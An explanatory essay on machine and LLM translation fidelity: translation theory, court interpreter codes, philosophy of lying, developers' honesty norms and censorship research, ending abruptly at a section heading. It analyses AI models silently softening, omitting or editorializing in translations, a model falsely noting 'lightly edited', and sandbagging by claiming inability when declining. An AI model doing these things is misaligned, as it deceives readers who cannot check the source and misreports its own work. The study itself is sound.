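# Faithful translation as a test of whether AI models change meaning without saying so

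## Machine translation and what counts as a faithful rendering

Machine translation uses a computer program to turn text in one human language (the source text) into text in another (the target text). People mostly use it when they cannot read the source language, so they can judge whether the target text reads well but cannot directly check whether it matches the source text. A program could drop a clause, soften an insult or add an explanation, and the reader would still trust the result.

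Whether an undisclosed change in meaning is a mistake, a reasonable choice or dishonesty depends on what a faithful rendering would have been. Translators, who work with writing, and interpreters, who work with speech, argued about what counts as faithful long before machine translation existed.

### How the two kinds of system translate

A dedicated translation system is a model that does nothing but translate. The classic Google Translate engine is the best-known example. Its developers gather millions of sentences that humans have already translated, from places like parliamentary records and film subtitles, and train a neural network on the pairs. The network splits the source text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One half of the network, the encoder, converts the tokens into lists of numbers that represent each token in its context. The other half, the decoder, writes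 the target text one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. For a source text x, the probability of a whole target text y is the product of those steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Training raises this product for translations that humans wrote. When the model translates, a search procedure typically keeps a few promising partial translations and outputs the most probable complete one it finds.

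Nearly everything such a system has learned about writing therefore comes from what human translators did with similar sentences. It can still be inaccurate, for example by dropping a clause from a long sentence, and it copies biases in its data. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", and for years Google Translate turned "o bir doktor" into "he is a doctor" and "o bir hemşire" into "she is a nurse". But no stage of such a system's training rewarded it for being agreeable.

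A large language model (LLM), such as GPT, Claude, Gemini or Qwen, is a general text generator that can translate on request. Its developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text in many languages, some of which includes translations beside their originals. The user types a request and pastes in the source text, and the model continues from there. The arithmetic is the same product as before, except that every step also depends on the request and the rest of the conversation. This is why a user can get a formal translation, or one that a ten-year-old could follow, by asking for it.

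Post-training, a later stage, shapes a model's helpfulness, tone and refusals. People write example answers for the model to imitate. People or other models also compare pairs of its answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Most of those comparisons concern conversational qualities, such as whether an answer is useful and polite, treats a disputed topic evenly, or declines to produce abuse. The same weights produce translations, so a tendency to soften language, add context or avoid slurs can appear even when the slur is somebody else's and the user only wants to know what that person wrote. How often this happens has to be measured. Developers also post-train models on translation itself, which works against these tendencies. Some firms now build their translation products on language models, so translation systems and language models are less distinct than they were.

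### One hostile sentence, five renderings

Take an invented sentence about an invented party, of a kind that turns up in any election campaign: *Los parásitos del Partido del Río vendieron el puerto a sus amigos y ahora se ríen de los pescadores a los que arruinaron.*

| Rendering | English |
|---|---|
| Faithful | The parasites of the River Party sold the port to their friends, and now they are laughing at the fishermen they ruined. |
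| Shortened | The parasites of the River Party sold the port to their friends. |
| Softened | Self-serving figures in the River Party sold the port to their associates, and now they show little sympathy for the fishermen who lost out. |
| Expanded | The parasites of the River Party, which governs the province, sold the port to their friends, though the party denies this, and now they are laughing at the fishermen they ruined. |
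| Recast | The parasites of the River Party opened the port to investors they trusted, and now the fishermen they ruined feel mocked. |

The shortened version is a case of omission, since it leaves out the fishermen. Softening keeps a counterpart for each element but weakens it, so "parasites" become "self-serving figures" and ruin becomes losing out. The expanded version makes two very different additions. One tells a foreign reader what any local already knows, and the other answers the accusation on the party's behalf. The last version is a case of reframing, which presents the same content from another point of view. It describes the sale as an opening to investors, as the party itself might, and turns the laughter, which the writer asserted as a fact, into something the fishermen feel.

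The kinds overlap. Deleting the word "parasites" is an omission, but it also softens the sentence. A translation can be harsher than the original, for instance if it renders *amigos* as "cronies" instead of "friends". This fits best under addition, because "cronies" adds contempt that the Spanish word does not itself carry. Two competent translators could disagree about that, since *amigos* is hardly affectionate in this context. All five versions are fluent English, and an English reader who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the others existed.

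### What translation scholars have meant by fidelity

The American linguist and Bible translator Eugene Nida started *Principles of Correspondence* (1964) from the premise that no two languages are identical in what their words mean or how they arrange them. Nida concluded that "there can be no fully exact translations". A translator therefore has to look for the closest equivalent, and Nida distinguished two possible meanings of "closest".

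Formal equivalence matches the form and content of the message, translating a sentence as a sentence and a concept as a concept. Its purest case is a gloss translation, which keeps the New Testament's "holy kiss" and adds a footnote explaining that people once greeted each other that way. Dynamic equivalence aims to give new readers substantially the same relation to the message that the first readers had. One English version of the New Testament therefore replaced the holy kiss with "a hearty handshake all around", and a translator working for people who have never seen snow may replace "white as snow" with "white as egret feathers". Nida thought the choice between the two depended on the message, the purposes of the author and translator, and the audience.

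The softened version of the River Party sentence seems to fail by the standard of dynamic equivalence as well as the formal one, even though dynamic equivalence sounds permissive. The Spanish sentence is meant to make its readers angry or contemptuous, and a translation that only informs English readers doesn't have that effect. The dynamic standard would permit a different insult of equal force if "parasite" were not insulting in the target language.

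Critics still thought Nida had conceded too much. *Towards a Better General Theory of Equivalent Effect* (1996) recounts Peter Newmark's objection that the theory favours readers at the author's expense. Newmark wanted "expressive texts" kept closer to the original even where readers would not understand them. The article also says Nida's theory is unclear on whether cultural adaptations, such as the handshake, are legitimate.

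From the late 1970s, the German scholars Hans Vermeer and Katharina Reiss argued that a translation's purpose, rather than the source text, should determine how it is made. They called this skopos theory, from the Greek word for "aim". For example, a translator may rearrange a washing-machine manual if that helps people wash their clothes. Under this theory, a softened River Party sentence could be a good translation if a client had commissioned a calm summary of campaign themes for a trade delegation. But the client sets the purpose, and someone who pastes in the sentence and types "translate this" hasn't asked for such a summary. A system that softens the sentence anyway substitutes a purpose the user didn't give it. Christiane Nord, a student of Reiss, added a condition of loyalty, which requires that the translator not mislead the author or the readers about what the translation does,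 whatever its purpose.

Shoshana Blum-Kulka's work in the 1980s focused more on what translators do than on what they ought to do. Her explicitation hypothesis is that translations tend to spell out more than their originals, beyond what the differences between the two languages require. For example, a translator might render "He fell. The step was icy" as "He fell because the step was icy." The hypothesis matters for any test of machine translation because it implies that human translators also add things, routinely and without any agenda. A translation that is somewhat longer and more connected than its source is therefore not evidence of meddling. Adding "Though the party denies this" is different, because no reader could have inferred it from the Spanish text.

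In *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995), Lawrence Venuti attacked the ideal, taken for granted by most of his predecessors, that a translation should read like an original. Nida, for example, quotes with approval a Bible translator who held that the best translation "makes the reader forget that it is a translation at all". Venuti objected that fluent prose gives readers the illusion of direct access to the author. It hides the translator's labour and the decisions that adapted the foreign text to the reader's own culture, a process he called domestication. He preferred translations that leave some of the foreignness showing. He was criticising publishers and reviewers in Britain and America, but language models also write very fluently, which removes the awkward phrasing that might have sent a suspicious reader back to the original. An unmarked change in such prose can leave the reader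 with a false belief about what the author wrote, which can raise a question about honesty.

### What the professional codes require

Court interpreters work under strict rules because people have to rely on their interpretation, as readers of a machine translation rely on the translation. California Courts' *Professional Standards and Ethics for California Court Interpreters* (2025) tells interpreters that judges, jurors, witnesses and defendants "will have only your interpretation to rely on". The state's rule requires them to interpret "without embellishing, omitting, or editing". Under the federal court standards in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Code of Ethics*, interpreters must preserve the level of language, and must not alter, omit, add or explain anything. Nevada's definition of interpreting, in the commentary from Nevada Courts (2025), also covers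 tone, style and register.

Under California's guidance, an interpreter may not change "gentleman" to "guy" or convert twenty kilos to pounds. If a witness describes "a very large, gigantic, enormous car", the interpreter must keep all three adjectives. An ambiguous remark must stay ambiguous if the target language allows it; otherwise, the interpreter asks for clarification. Interpreters must also preserve speakers' errors, double negatives, nonsense and profanity. Under a separate standard, courts are to instruct interpreters to render slang, vulgarisms and epithets in a way that conveys the intended meaning.

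A faithful rendering can depart from the literal wording to preserve the meaning. California interpreters replace an idiom with an equivalent one, and translate it literally only if no equivalent exists. The Iowa Legislature's *Interpreters' Code of Conduct* (2017) requires interpreters to give the court "the closest natural equivalent" of the message, without altering, omitting or adding any meaning. The quoted phrase derives from Nida.

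AUSIT (2012), from the Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators, covers both professions and comes closest to naming the four kinds of change. The institute's members "do not soften, strengthen or alter the messages being conveyed". That rule appears under impartiality, while the ban on omission and distortion appears under accuracy, perhaps because AUSIT regards softening as a way of taking sides. Interpreters must convey even obvious untruths as the speaker told them. Translators have a little more room. They first find out the purpose of the translation, then render the meaning completely and impartially, in keeping with that purpose and within what the target language and culture allow. If the source contains a factual error, an ambiguity or discriminatory language, the translator generally brings it to the client's attention.

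The written rules for conference interpreters are a partial exception. The *Code of professional ethics* (2014, last updated 2018) of AIIC, their international association, covers secrecy, qualifications, collegiality and working conditions, but has no article on fidelity. The rule appears instead in AIIC's 2004 practical guide. According to *Simultaneous Conference Interpreting and a Supernorm That Governs It All* (Zwischenberger, 2015), the guide states that interpreters "must never change or add to the speaker's message".

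In autumn 2008 Zwischenberger also sent a questionnaire to about 2,500 of the members, and 704 replied. On a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree), they gave an average of 5.58 to the statement that an interpretation should affect its listeners as the original affects the speaker's audience, which is nearly identical to Nida's dynamic equivalence. But the statement "If a speaker's words clash with cultural conventions I try to moderate them" averaged 3.97, with answers spread widely. Older and more experienced interpreters agreed more with intervening in general, and one wrote that "sometimes you do the speaker a kindness by leaving some of the original out". These are opinions about practice from under a third of the membership, and clashes with cultural conventions include more than politics. Still, the figures suggest that not all professional interpreters leave the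 message unchanged.

### Licensed and silent changes

A definition has to allow the egret feathers and the rearranged manual but rule out the denial that was not in the source. A departure from the source's wording is a licensed change if the target language forced it, the user asked for it, or readers of this kind of translation expect it. A silent change is a change of meaning that meets none of these conditions and that nothing in the output reveals. A silent change is editorializing when it follows a preference about the content, such as shielding one side or moderating a tone.

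French speakers say *il pleut des cordes* ("it is raining ropes") for a downpour. English doesn't have this idiom, so the translator must give up either the image or natural phrasing, and "it's pouring" is acceptable under the first question. "It's drizzling" also avoids the ropes, but it isn't acceptable because it makes the rain lighter. A reason for changing the text justifies only as much change as it requires, and the missing idiom doesn't require changing how hard it is raining.

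Suppose a French article mentions the SNCF, and the English version has "the SNCF, the French state railway". English doesn't require the addition and the user didn't ask for it, but newspaper readers expect this sort of help, so it is justified in a news translation under the third question. In an American courtroom, the same four words would break the rule against explanation. "The SNCF, the strike-prone French railway" would be unjustified in either setting, because it gives an opinion where readers expect an identification.

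Japanese speakers attach *-sensei* to the names of teachers, doctors, lawyers and politicians. A translator working into English has to choose "Dr", "Professor", "Mr" or nothing, so some change is unavoidable. It is harder to translate a missing honorific. A Japanese speaker can insult an opponent by pointedly leaving it off, but English speakers use bare surnames all the time, so even an accurate translation loses the insult. That loss is acceptable because it comes from a difference between the languages, but only a note could show readers the hostility they would otherwise miss.

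Nida thought it obvious that a translation for children cannot be the same as one for specialists. If the user asks for a version for eight-year-olds, under the second question the model can shorten sentences, leave out gore and write "greedy people" instead of "parasites". It can't say that the River Party saved the port, because the user asked for a simpler story and changing who did what to whom doesn't make it simpler. If the user had asked only for a translation, the same simplified text would contain a silent change in nearly every line.

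The third question is the weakest. Expectations differ between readers, most users never state what kind of translation they want, and Zwischenberger's interpreters disagreed about moderating a speaker. The question also risks circularity, because if language models soften insults for long enough, people may come to expect it, and that expectation would then justify the softening. One fix is to count only the expectations readers would still hold after learning what the source says. Readers would not mind learning that "the French state railway" was the translator's gloss, but they might well feel manipulated if they learned that the original had "parasites".

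### The objection that no translation is neutral

Many translation scholars would reject the search for an unaltered message. Nida conceded that translating always involves some interpretation. Viezzi (2020), in *Rules of Professional Conduct*, compared more than twenty codes and similar documents for interpreters. All of them forbid additions, omissions and distortions, but Viezzi concluded that the idea of accuracy behind the ban is fuzzy. It is unclear, for example, whether *bonjour* is an accurate translation of "good morning". An earlier edition of the California guide treated "yes, I did" as an inaccurate rendering of a plain "yes", but Viezzi doubts that it adds any information. Viezzi also considers neutrality impossible, because the interpreter's presence affects the conversation. The objection is that if every rendering is somebody's version, calling one altered only means that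 the critic would have preferred another.

The River Party sentence shows that much of this is right. Spanish *se ríen* can mean "they laugh" or "they are laughing", and English makes the translator choose. *Amigos* also leaves room for argument. Even a careful translator can't avoid such decisions. But "parasites" has the same literal sense as *parásitos* and is much the same insult, so the translator didn't need to write "self-serving figures". Having to make some choices doesn't excuse a change that the translator could easily have avoided. In some cases competent people won't be able to settle whether a change was avoidable, and a sensible test would set those aside.

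Viezzi similarly distinguishes neutrality from impartiality and holds that interpreters can be expected only to be impartial. Healthcare is the main exception, since one American code lets an interpreter act as a patient's advocate when health or dignity is at risk. Elsewhere, translators who object strongly to a text are expected to turn it down. In Viezzi's example, a translator may refuse a contract for *Mein Kampf* on moral grounds, but one who signs it has undertaken to produce the best translation possible. AUSIT likewise has translators decline a job or offer to withdraw when their personal beliefs make impartiality difficult. A client who is turned down knows to look for another translator, but one who receives a *Mein Kampf* that was softened without notice has no reason to.

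## When an unmarked change is dishonest rather than mistaken

Someone who reads a silently softened *Mein Kampf* comes away with a false belief about what Hitler wrote. A careless translator could produce the same belief by accident, so the belief alone doesn't show that anybody was dishonest. The case for calling a silent change dishonest starts from five premises:

1. Handing over a translation tells the reader "this is what the source says".
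2. The reader relies on the translation and usually cannot check it.
3. The change is not licensed by the target language, the user's request or readers' expectations.
4. The system could have rendered the passage faithfully.
5. Nothing in the output signals the change.

If all five hold, the system led the reader to a false belief about what somebody said, and it could have avoided doing so.

An unmarked correction gives the reader a false belief about what the source says, even when the correction is accurate. Suppose a Polish newspaper reports that a factory closure eliminated 1,200 jobs, the true figure is 1,400, and a model writes 1,400 in its English translation without noting the change. The reader learns the correct figure but wrongly believes the newspaper reported it, which matters if they want to know how reliable the newspaper is.

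### Lying, misleading and deceiving

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), no definition of lying is universally accepted. Under the traditional definition, to lie is to tell another person something you believe is false, intending them to believe it. The statement can turn out to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, which he thinks is untrue. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner has still lied. Someone who sincerely reports weapons that don't exist, however, is only mistaken. A person who falsely denies having homework has lied even if nobody believes the denial.

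Deceiving someone means causing them to hold a false belief, so an attempt that fails is not deception. A person can deceive without stating anything, for example by wearing a police uniform, packing a bag as if for a holiday, or keeping quiet. The philosopher Thomas Carson defines deceiving as intentionally causing someone to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe to be true. He uses "mislead" more broadly, for causing false beliefs with or without intention.

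People can also deceive with true statements. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. On the traditional definition, Mary hasn't lied, although she is trying to deceive John.

The shortened version of the River Party sentence works much like Mary's answer. "The parasites of the River Party sold the port to their friends" is accurate but leaves out the ruined fishermen. Most definitions of lying that require a statement rule out lying by omission, but they leave room for deceiving by omission. Here the reader falsely believes that the original sentence ended where the translation ended. Some philosophers would count the omission as deception even if the reader only lacked a belief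 about the fishermen. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) cites Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan for the view that deceiving can include preventing someone from acquiring a true belief.

The softened version, "Self-serving figures in the River Party sold the port to their associates", is harder to classify because nobody asserts it in their own voice. The Spanish author never wrote it, and the system isn't claiming anything about a port. But the system falsely implies that the Spanish text says this. People often leave such claims unspoken. If someone asks "What did she say?" and gets the answer "That she's leaving", the answer is about her words, even though it doesn't contain "she said".

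A softened translation could be a lie about the source if the system believed the translation was inaccurate and intended the reader to accept it as accurate. Both conditions are very hard to establish for a language model. We can call any silent change that leaves the reader with a false belief "misleading" without assuming anything about what goes on inside the model. "Deceptive" requires an intention or something that can stand in for one. "Lie" is rarely the best word, because it requires the most evidence and, on the traditional definition, excludes omissions.

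### Whether a translation asserts anything

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that lying requires a commitment to the truth of a false proposition. Jokes, fiction and role play lack that commitment, so an actor who says "I have poisoned the king" isn't confessing. Translating seems to be another kind of performance. When a court interpreter says "I never touched him", nobody thinks the interpreter is denying an assault. If translators only perform other people's words, perhaps they assert nothing and can't be dishonest.

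But the interpreter does vouch that this is what the defendant said, and the court relies on that, even though the interpreter takes no position on whether the defendant touched anyone. If performing somebody else's words cancelled that commitment too, a court could learn nothing from interpreters. Charles Fried, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers, treats an assertion as an implicit promise that the statement is true, and wrote that in a lie "the promise is made and broken at the same moment". A translator implicitly promises that the two texts match.

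The strength of the promise to preserve meaning depends on the request. Someone who wants English lyrics that fit the tune of a French song should expect only a loose resemblance to the French. Someone who pastes in a letter from a foreign landlord and asks what it says needs an accurate account of its contents. A bare "translate this" seems much closer to the second request than to the first.

Sometimes someone other than the model promises that a translation is faithful. If a social network shows a post in English under the label "translated from Spanish", the company has told readers that the texts match. A silent change by the model misleads readers just as much, but the company is the one that vouched for the translation.

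### What readers expect

Carson describes two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their limits and know this about each other. When one says "That is the highest I can go", the other doesn't take it as a guarantee, and on Carson's account it is not a lie. If every reader knew that chatbots tone down insults, a toned-down insult might be no more dishonest than the negotiator's claim. Readers do know that machine translation makes mistakes, and companies remind them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, mentions a general disclaimer in ChatGPT that asks users to check important facts.

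However, the negotiators know which way to correct each other's numbers. A reader who has seen only a general warning about mistakes can't tell whether the original Spanish for "self-serving figures" was harsher, milder or just different. Most would probably suspect a clumsy phrase before a missing insult. The advice to check the translation also does little for someone who doesn't read Spanish. They could ask a second model, but if both models soften insults, their agreement would give false reassurance.

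The objection holds where people expect a specific kind of change. People who watch a violent film on daytime television know that the broadcaster cut the swearing, so the milder dialogue doesn't mislead them about the original. Users of a translation app for young children may have a similar expectation, but most users of a general chatbot don't.

Whether a translation deceives depends partly on who reads it. A bilingual editor who uses a model for a first draft and spots "self-serving figures" has not been deceived, because she has no false belief. The same output would deceive a colleague who doesn't know Spanish. Since people mostly use machine translation for languages they can't read, developers should assume that the reader can't check the translation.

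### Inability and unmarked guesses

A model can hardly be blamed for missing an insult that wasn't in its training data. Many translation errors are of this kind, and a dropped clause or a misread idiom need not be dishonest. *AI Deception* (2025) separates deception from hallucination, which it describes as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source material provided. Taken literally, that description covers every silent change in a translation, including partisan ones, so unfaithfulness can't distinguish a dishonest change from an error. It matters more whether the system could have produced a faithful version, and whether its changes consistently shift the meaning in one direction.

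Neither is visible in a single translated sentence. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* opens with a parent who has decided that a toddler has had enough raisins and tells her there are none left. The parent calls this a kind of sandbagging, intentionally downplaying or denying what one can do. The post describes similar behaviour in Anthropic's Claude models, which sometimes claim to be unable to do something when they are declining to do it. A translation is harder to judge because it usually contains no claim of inability to check. The phrase "self-serving figures" looks the same whether the model lacked the word "parasites" or avoided it. Investigators need other evidence, such as a correct translation of the same word in a neutral text, or written reasoning that contains what the answer leaves out. Researchers have looked for such reasoning in the Chinese model DeepSeek.

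A model that gets a word wrong because it can't do better isn't being dishonest, but it may be if it presents a guess as a certainty. In an example from Bas van Fraassen, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael convinces Gertrude that a bridge is safe when he has no idea whether it is, and the bridge is in fact dangerous. Michael doesn't believe the bridge is unsafe, yet he seems to deceive her. Seana Shiffrin holds that people who assert a claim without qualification while agnostic about it are lying.

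Translators often face a version of Michael's situation. A Korean sentence may have no stated subject, and English usually requires one. If a model gives "he" and "she" nearly equal probability and then writes "he", the English reader sees a definite statement about a man. This is a lesser fault than replacing an insult whose meaning is clear, since the model had to supply a subject. But it could have added a note that the Korean doesn't specify the person's gender.

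### Deception without intention

The objection about intention is the most serious, because many philosophers hold that nobody can deceive by accident. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects to hear about C. S. Lewis. The dictionary definition of deceiving, "to cause to believe what is false", implies that Steffi deceived him. Carson and others would say she only misled him, although a minority, including Chisholm and Feehan, think deception can be inadvertent.

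*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) applies the stricter view to AI. It counts an LLM as deceptive only if the model deliberately hides or invents facts to make someone believe something "that the LLM itself considers false". By this standard, calling a softened translation deceptive requires evidence of both deceptive intention and deceptive behaviour.

Several philosophers now deny that lying requires an intention to deceive, a challenge that *Lying and Deception* takes up. A frightened witness who gives false testimony, without hoping that anyone in court will believe it, still seems to be lying. Calling a model's unmarked change a lie may therefore not imply an intention to deceive, but it does imply that the model disbelieves what it wrote. Whether language models have beliefs is about as contentious as whether they have intentions.

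Functional accounts define deception by what it does. Some moths, for example, have markings like eyes on their wings. The moths intend nothing, but the markings exist because they fooled birds that might have eaten the moths' ancestors. Training could produce something comparable in a model. If the people who compared answers during post-training preferred gentle wording, softening raised the model's reward, the number that training pushes a model to increase. The habit would exist because of its effect on those people, whether or not the model has anything like a purpose.

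*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports an account of deception by Park and colleagues, in which an AI system deceives when it systematically gives people false beliefs while pursuing something other than the truth. A habit of softening insults in translation fits this account quite well, because it systematically gives readers false beliefs about authors while pursuing pleasantness rather than the truth about the source.

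*AI Deception* also avoids attributing intentions, but its definition adds the condition that the false beliefs change the receiver's actions in favour of the signaler. This condition fits translation awkwardly, because when a model softens attacks on the River Party, it is the party that benefits. The definition would apply only if "in favour of" could include the reward the model earned in training, or an advantage to the company or government behind it.

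*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) contains the definition that is easiest to turn into a test, adapted from an earlier one by Ward and colleagues. An algorithm is deceptive if it causes someone to accept a false proposition as true and does not itself operate as though the proposition were true. In the softened translation from Spanish, the false proposition is that the author called the politicians self-serving. After the model has produced that translation, a tester can ask it what the author called them. If it answers "parasites", it isn't operating as though the proposition were true, and the translation meets the definition.

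The adapted definition could also cover a chance slip, where a model writes the wrong word once and gives the right answer when asked. Ward and colleagues' definition would exclude this because it requires the deceiver to act intentionally. The adaptation drops that requirement without adding Park and colleagues' requirement that the behaviour be systematic, so it seems too broad for translation unless a tester also looks for a pattern.

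*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* accepts that Park and colleagues' functional definition is useful for classifying risks, but considers it too coarse to explain why a model produced a particular output. A model can repeat a common misconception only because its training text made the false continuation likely. Similarly, it might soften a translation because it learned from human translators, who sometimes tone down foreign politicians. It might also do so because it was rewarded for politeness, or because whoever built the app told it to. The English sentence would be the same in each case, but an engineer would have to fix the data, the reward or the instruction, depending on the cause. *AI Deception* concedes that analyses based on intention remain essential in some cases, such as when a model's reasoning suggests strategic manipulation.

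The critics are right about explanation, but a reader deciding whether to trust a translation only needs to know whether its changes are systematic, unlicensed, avoidable and unmarked. A system that makes such changes deceives its readers in the functional sense, whatever caused it to make them. The claim that the model *lied* would need evidence about its internal workings.

An unmarked change can also be dishonest because of the people responsible for the system. People can lie through machines, for instance by typing false answers into a cash machine. If a developer finds that its model softens attacks on one party but keeps selling it as a faithful translator, the model's state of mind hardly matters, because the developer knows the claim is false.

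### What developers' published norms imply

Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from them. The document's honesty norms apply to sincere assertions, which are claims Claude puts forward as true in its own voice, but not to performative assertions, which both sides understand are not Claude's own view. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi gives playing devil's advocate or another character as examples of performative assertions.

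This exempts the claims in the text being translated. Claude doesn't endorse the claim that the River Party's politicians are parasites by translating it, any more than the court interpreter does. But Claude sincerely implies that the English matches the Spanish, so the honesty norms should still apply to that implied claim.

Anthropic's constitution applies more directly here, because it lets Claude decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons but treats it as dishonest to hand over a watered-down result while pretending otherwise. If Claude won't reproduce a slur, it could refuse the job or leave a marked gap, but it would be dishonest to swap in a gentler word and present the result as the translation.

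Anthropic wrote both norms for answers and tasks in general, not specifically for translation. The one about weakened help also seems to assume that the model is holding something back. If training has only made mild wording more likely, the model may never decline anything, and it's unclear whether the norm covers that. The document might not apply to a translation-only model at all, since Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models and says that some specialised ones don't fully fit it.

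OpenAI is more explicit. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec (a newer one came out in August 2026) lists translation among the tasks that "transform" text, and instructs the model to change only what it was asked to change. In the spec's example, a user asks the model to add type labels to a function that contains a probable bug. In a chat, the model should add the labels, leave the bug alone and mention it underneath. By the same logic, a model that notices a wrong date while translating a Polish article into English should keep the date and point out the error separately. This is close to what AUSIT expects of human translators.

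The rule changes when software will process the output, for example when a developer asks for "just the translation". The model should then follow the instruction without comment, so if it softened an insult in a subtitle file, it would have nowhere to disclose the change. It should therefore translate the insult without softening it, unless keeping to the format would break a higher-level rule. In that case, OpenAI says the model should refuse, in plain text if necessary.

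OpenAI also limits a model's reasons for softening a translation. Under a separate rule, models should comply with limited requests to translate sensitive material the user supplies, even if they couldn't write it themselves. The company reasons that a user who already has the text gains little dangerous ability from a translation, and that many other tools could provide one. The rule doesn't override every other policy, but it means unpleasant content is generally not a reason to alter a text.

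Two of OpenAI's general honesty rules also apply here. "Do not lie" covers deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. Under the same rule, the model should be forthright about anything it does that a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential, and most people would be surprised to learn that their translator had removed an accusation. Another rule forbids models to pursue an agenda of their own, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints", which is close to a definition of editorializing.

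These rules have a gap, because developers can override the rule against lying with explicit instructions. By default, a model must not quietly follow a developer's instruction in a way that misleads the user. In OpenAI's example, a developer tells the model to use only metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles before it gives the distance in kilometres. A model told to avoid profanity should presumably also admit that it has left the swearing out of a letter. But the default doesn't cover instructions that the developer has explicitly marked as confidential. The developer of a translation app could therefore tell the model to soften text without saying so and have it comply, although OpenAI warns that using its models to mislead people may violate its usage policies.

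When honesty conflicts with confidentiality, OpenAI ranks refusing to answer above a lie of omission. That seems the right order for translation too. A refusal is annoying, but the user then knows to look elsewhere.

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. The norms are still useful to a tester because they show that silently softening a translation would often violate the developer's own standards as well as those of court interpreters.

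### Three invented cases

A model translates a long article about the River Party and turns *no vendió el puerto* ("it did not sell the port") into "it sold the port". The reader now believes that the journalist reported the opposite of what she wrote. On a second run the model gets this sentence right but makes a small mistake elsewhere, and over many articles its mistakes favour nobody. All five premises hold, since the reader relied on the text, the change was unlicensed and unmarked, and the second run shows that the model could have done better. But it would be odd to call the slip dishonest, since nothing about the content explains it. The five premises establish that a system misled someone avoidably. Calling the change dishonest also requires a reason to think that it followed a preference about the content. The slip may still do more damage than any softened insult, so developers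 have good reason to fix it.

**A consistent slip against one party.** A second model translates equal numbers of insults aimed at the River Party and at its rival, the Hill Party. It softens twelve of them, all aimed at the Hill Party, so English readers see harsher abuse of the River Party. If slips were independent and equally likely to affect either party, all twelve would affect the same one about once in 2,000 trials. The model also translates *parásitos* as "parasites" whenever the target is the River Party, so it can produce the word.

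A reader who saw only one of the twelve sentences would probably call it a loose translation. Together, the sentences are editorializing, and they meet Park and colleagues' definition of deception if the preference behind them counts as an outcome other than the truth. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* would still require evidence of a deliberate attempt. The preference might come from lopsided newspaper translations in the training data, in which case nobody planned it. That would affect how much to blame the developer, at least until the developer found out, but it wouldn't make the translations more trustworthy for someone trying to follow the election.

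**A softening announced in a note.** A third model writes "Self-serving figures in the River Party sold the port to their associates", and adds underneath, "I have toned this down. The original uses a dehumanising insult for the politicians." This is a poor, unfaithful translation that ignores what the user asked for, and a court interpreter who did it would break the rules. But the model hasn't deceived the reader, who knows the original was insulting and can ask for the exact word.

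That only works if the note is accurate. Suppose it had read "Lightly edited for readability". That would be a false statement by the system about what it had done. The objection that translators assert nothing doesn't apply, because the system isn't translating anyone else's words in the note. Nor does the excuse that readers expect some smoothing, because the note would lead them to expect only light edits.

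## Passages left out

An omission is content in the source text that has no counterpart in the translation, like the fishermen in the shortened River Party sentence. Shorter wording alone is not an omission. A translator who turns "each and every one of them" into "all of them" has only condensed the phrase. A court interpreter would have to keep the emphasis, but most readers wouldn't miss it. Even drastic condensing is acceptable when the user asks for a summary.

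Unlike an omission, a refusal is visible to the user, as when a model declines to translate hate speech. Accidental omissions are harder to tell from deliberate ones, because a missing clause looks the same either way. Over many texts, though, a system that drops clauses by accident should drop remarks about the weather about as often as remarks about a massacre.

### Filters and learned habits

A company can censor translations without changing the model by adding a filter, a separate program that searches text for forbidden content. According to ChinaFile's *II. Service-Level Censorship*, platforms in China generally use software that checks every post against a list of keywords. In a translation service, the filter can check the user's text, the model's translation, or both. The model may have translated a missing passage well before the filter deleted it.

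A model can also learn the habit during training, without anyone writing a rule for it. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) use the term "censorship bias" in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* for what a model picks up from state-censored text. Ahmed and Knockel had earlier found that even Western models avoided topics banned in China when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, but not when they wrote in Traditional Chinese. Human translators can absorb censorship in a similar way. *The fuzzy interface between censorship and self-censorship in translation* examines Chinese translations of *Lolita*, *Animal Farm* and *Deng Xiaoping* and describes how translators internalise outside pressure.

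Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, distinguish hard censorship, where a model refuses to answer, from soft censorship, where it answers but leaves out notable elements. They asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in up to six languages, and used the form of each refusal to infer its likely origin. An error message, or an identical canned reply to many different questions, suggests a filter outside the model, while a refusal in the model's own varying words suggests that it learned to refuse in post-training.

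Soft censorship was harder to measure because no standard exists for what a short biography must mention. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model left out an accusation or a credit that at least 80% of the models had included. They acknowledge that this method may exaggerate omissions by non-Western models, because most of the models were Western. They use "censorship" without implying intention, which they say is often impossible to assess. Omissions are easier to check in a translation because it can be compared with the source text.

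### Five translation services in China

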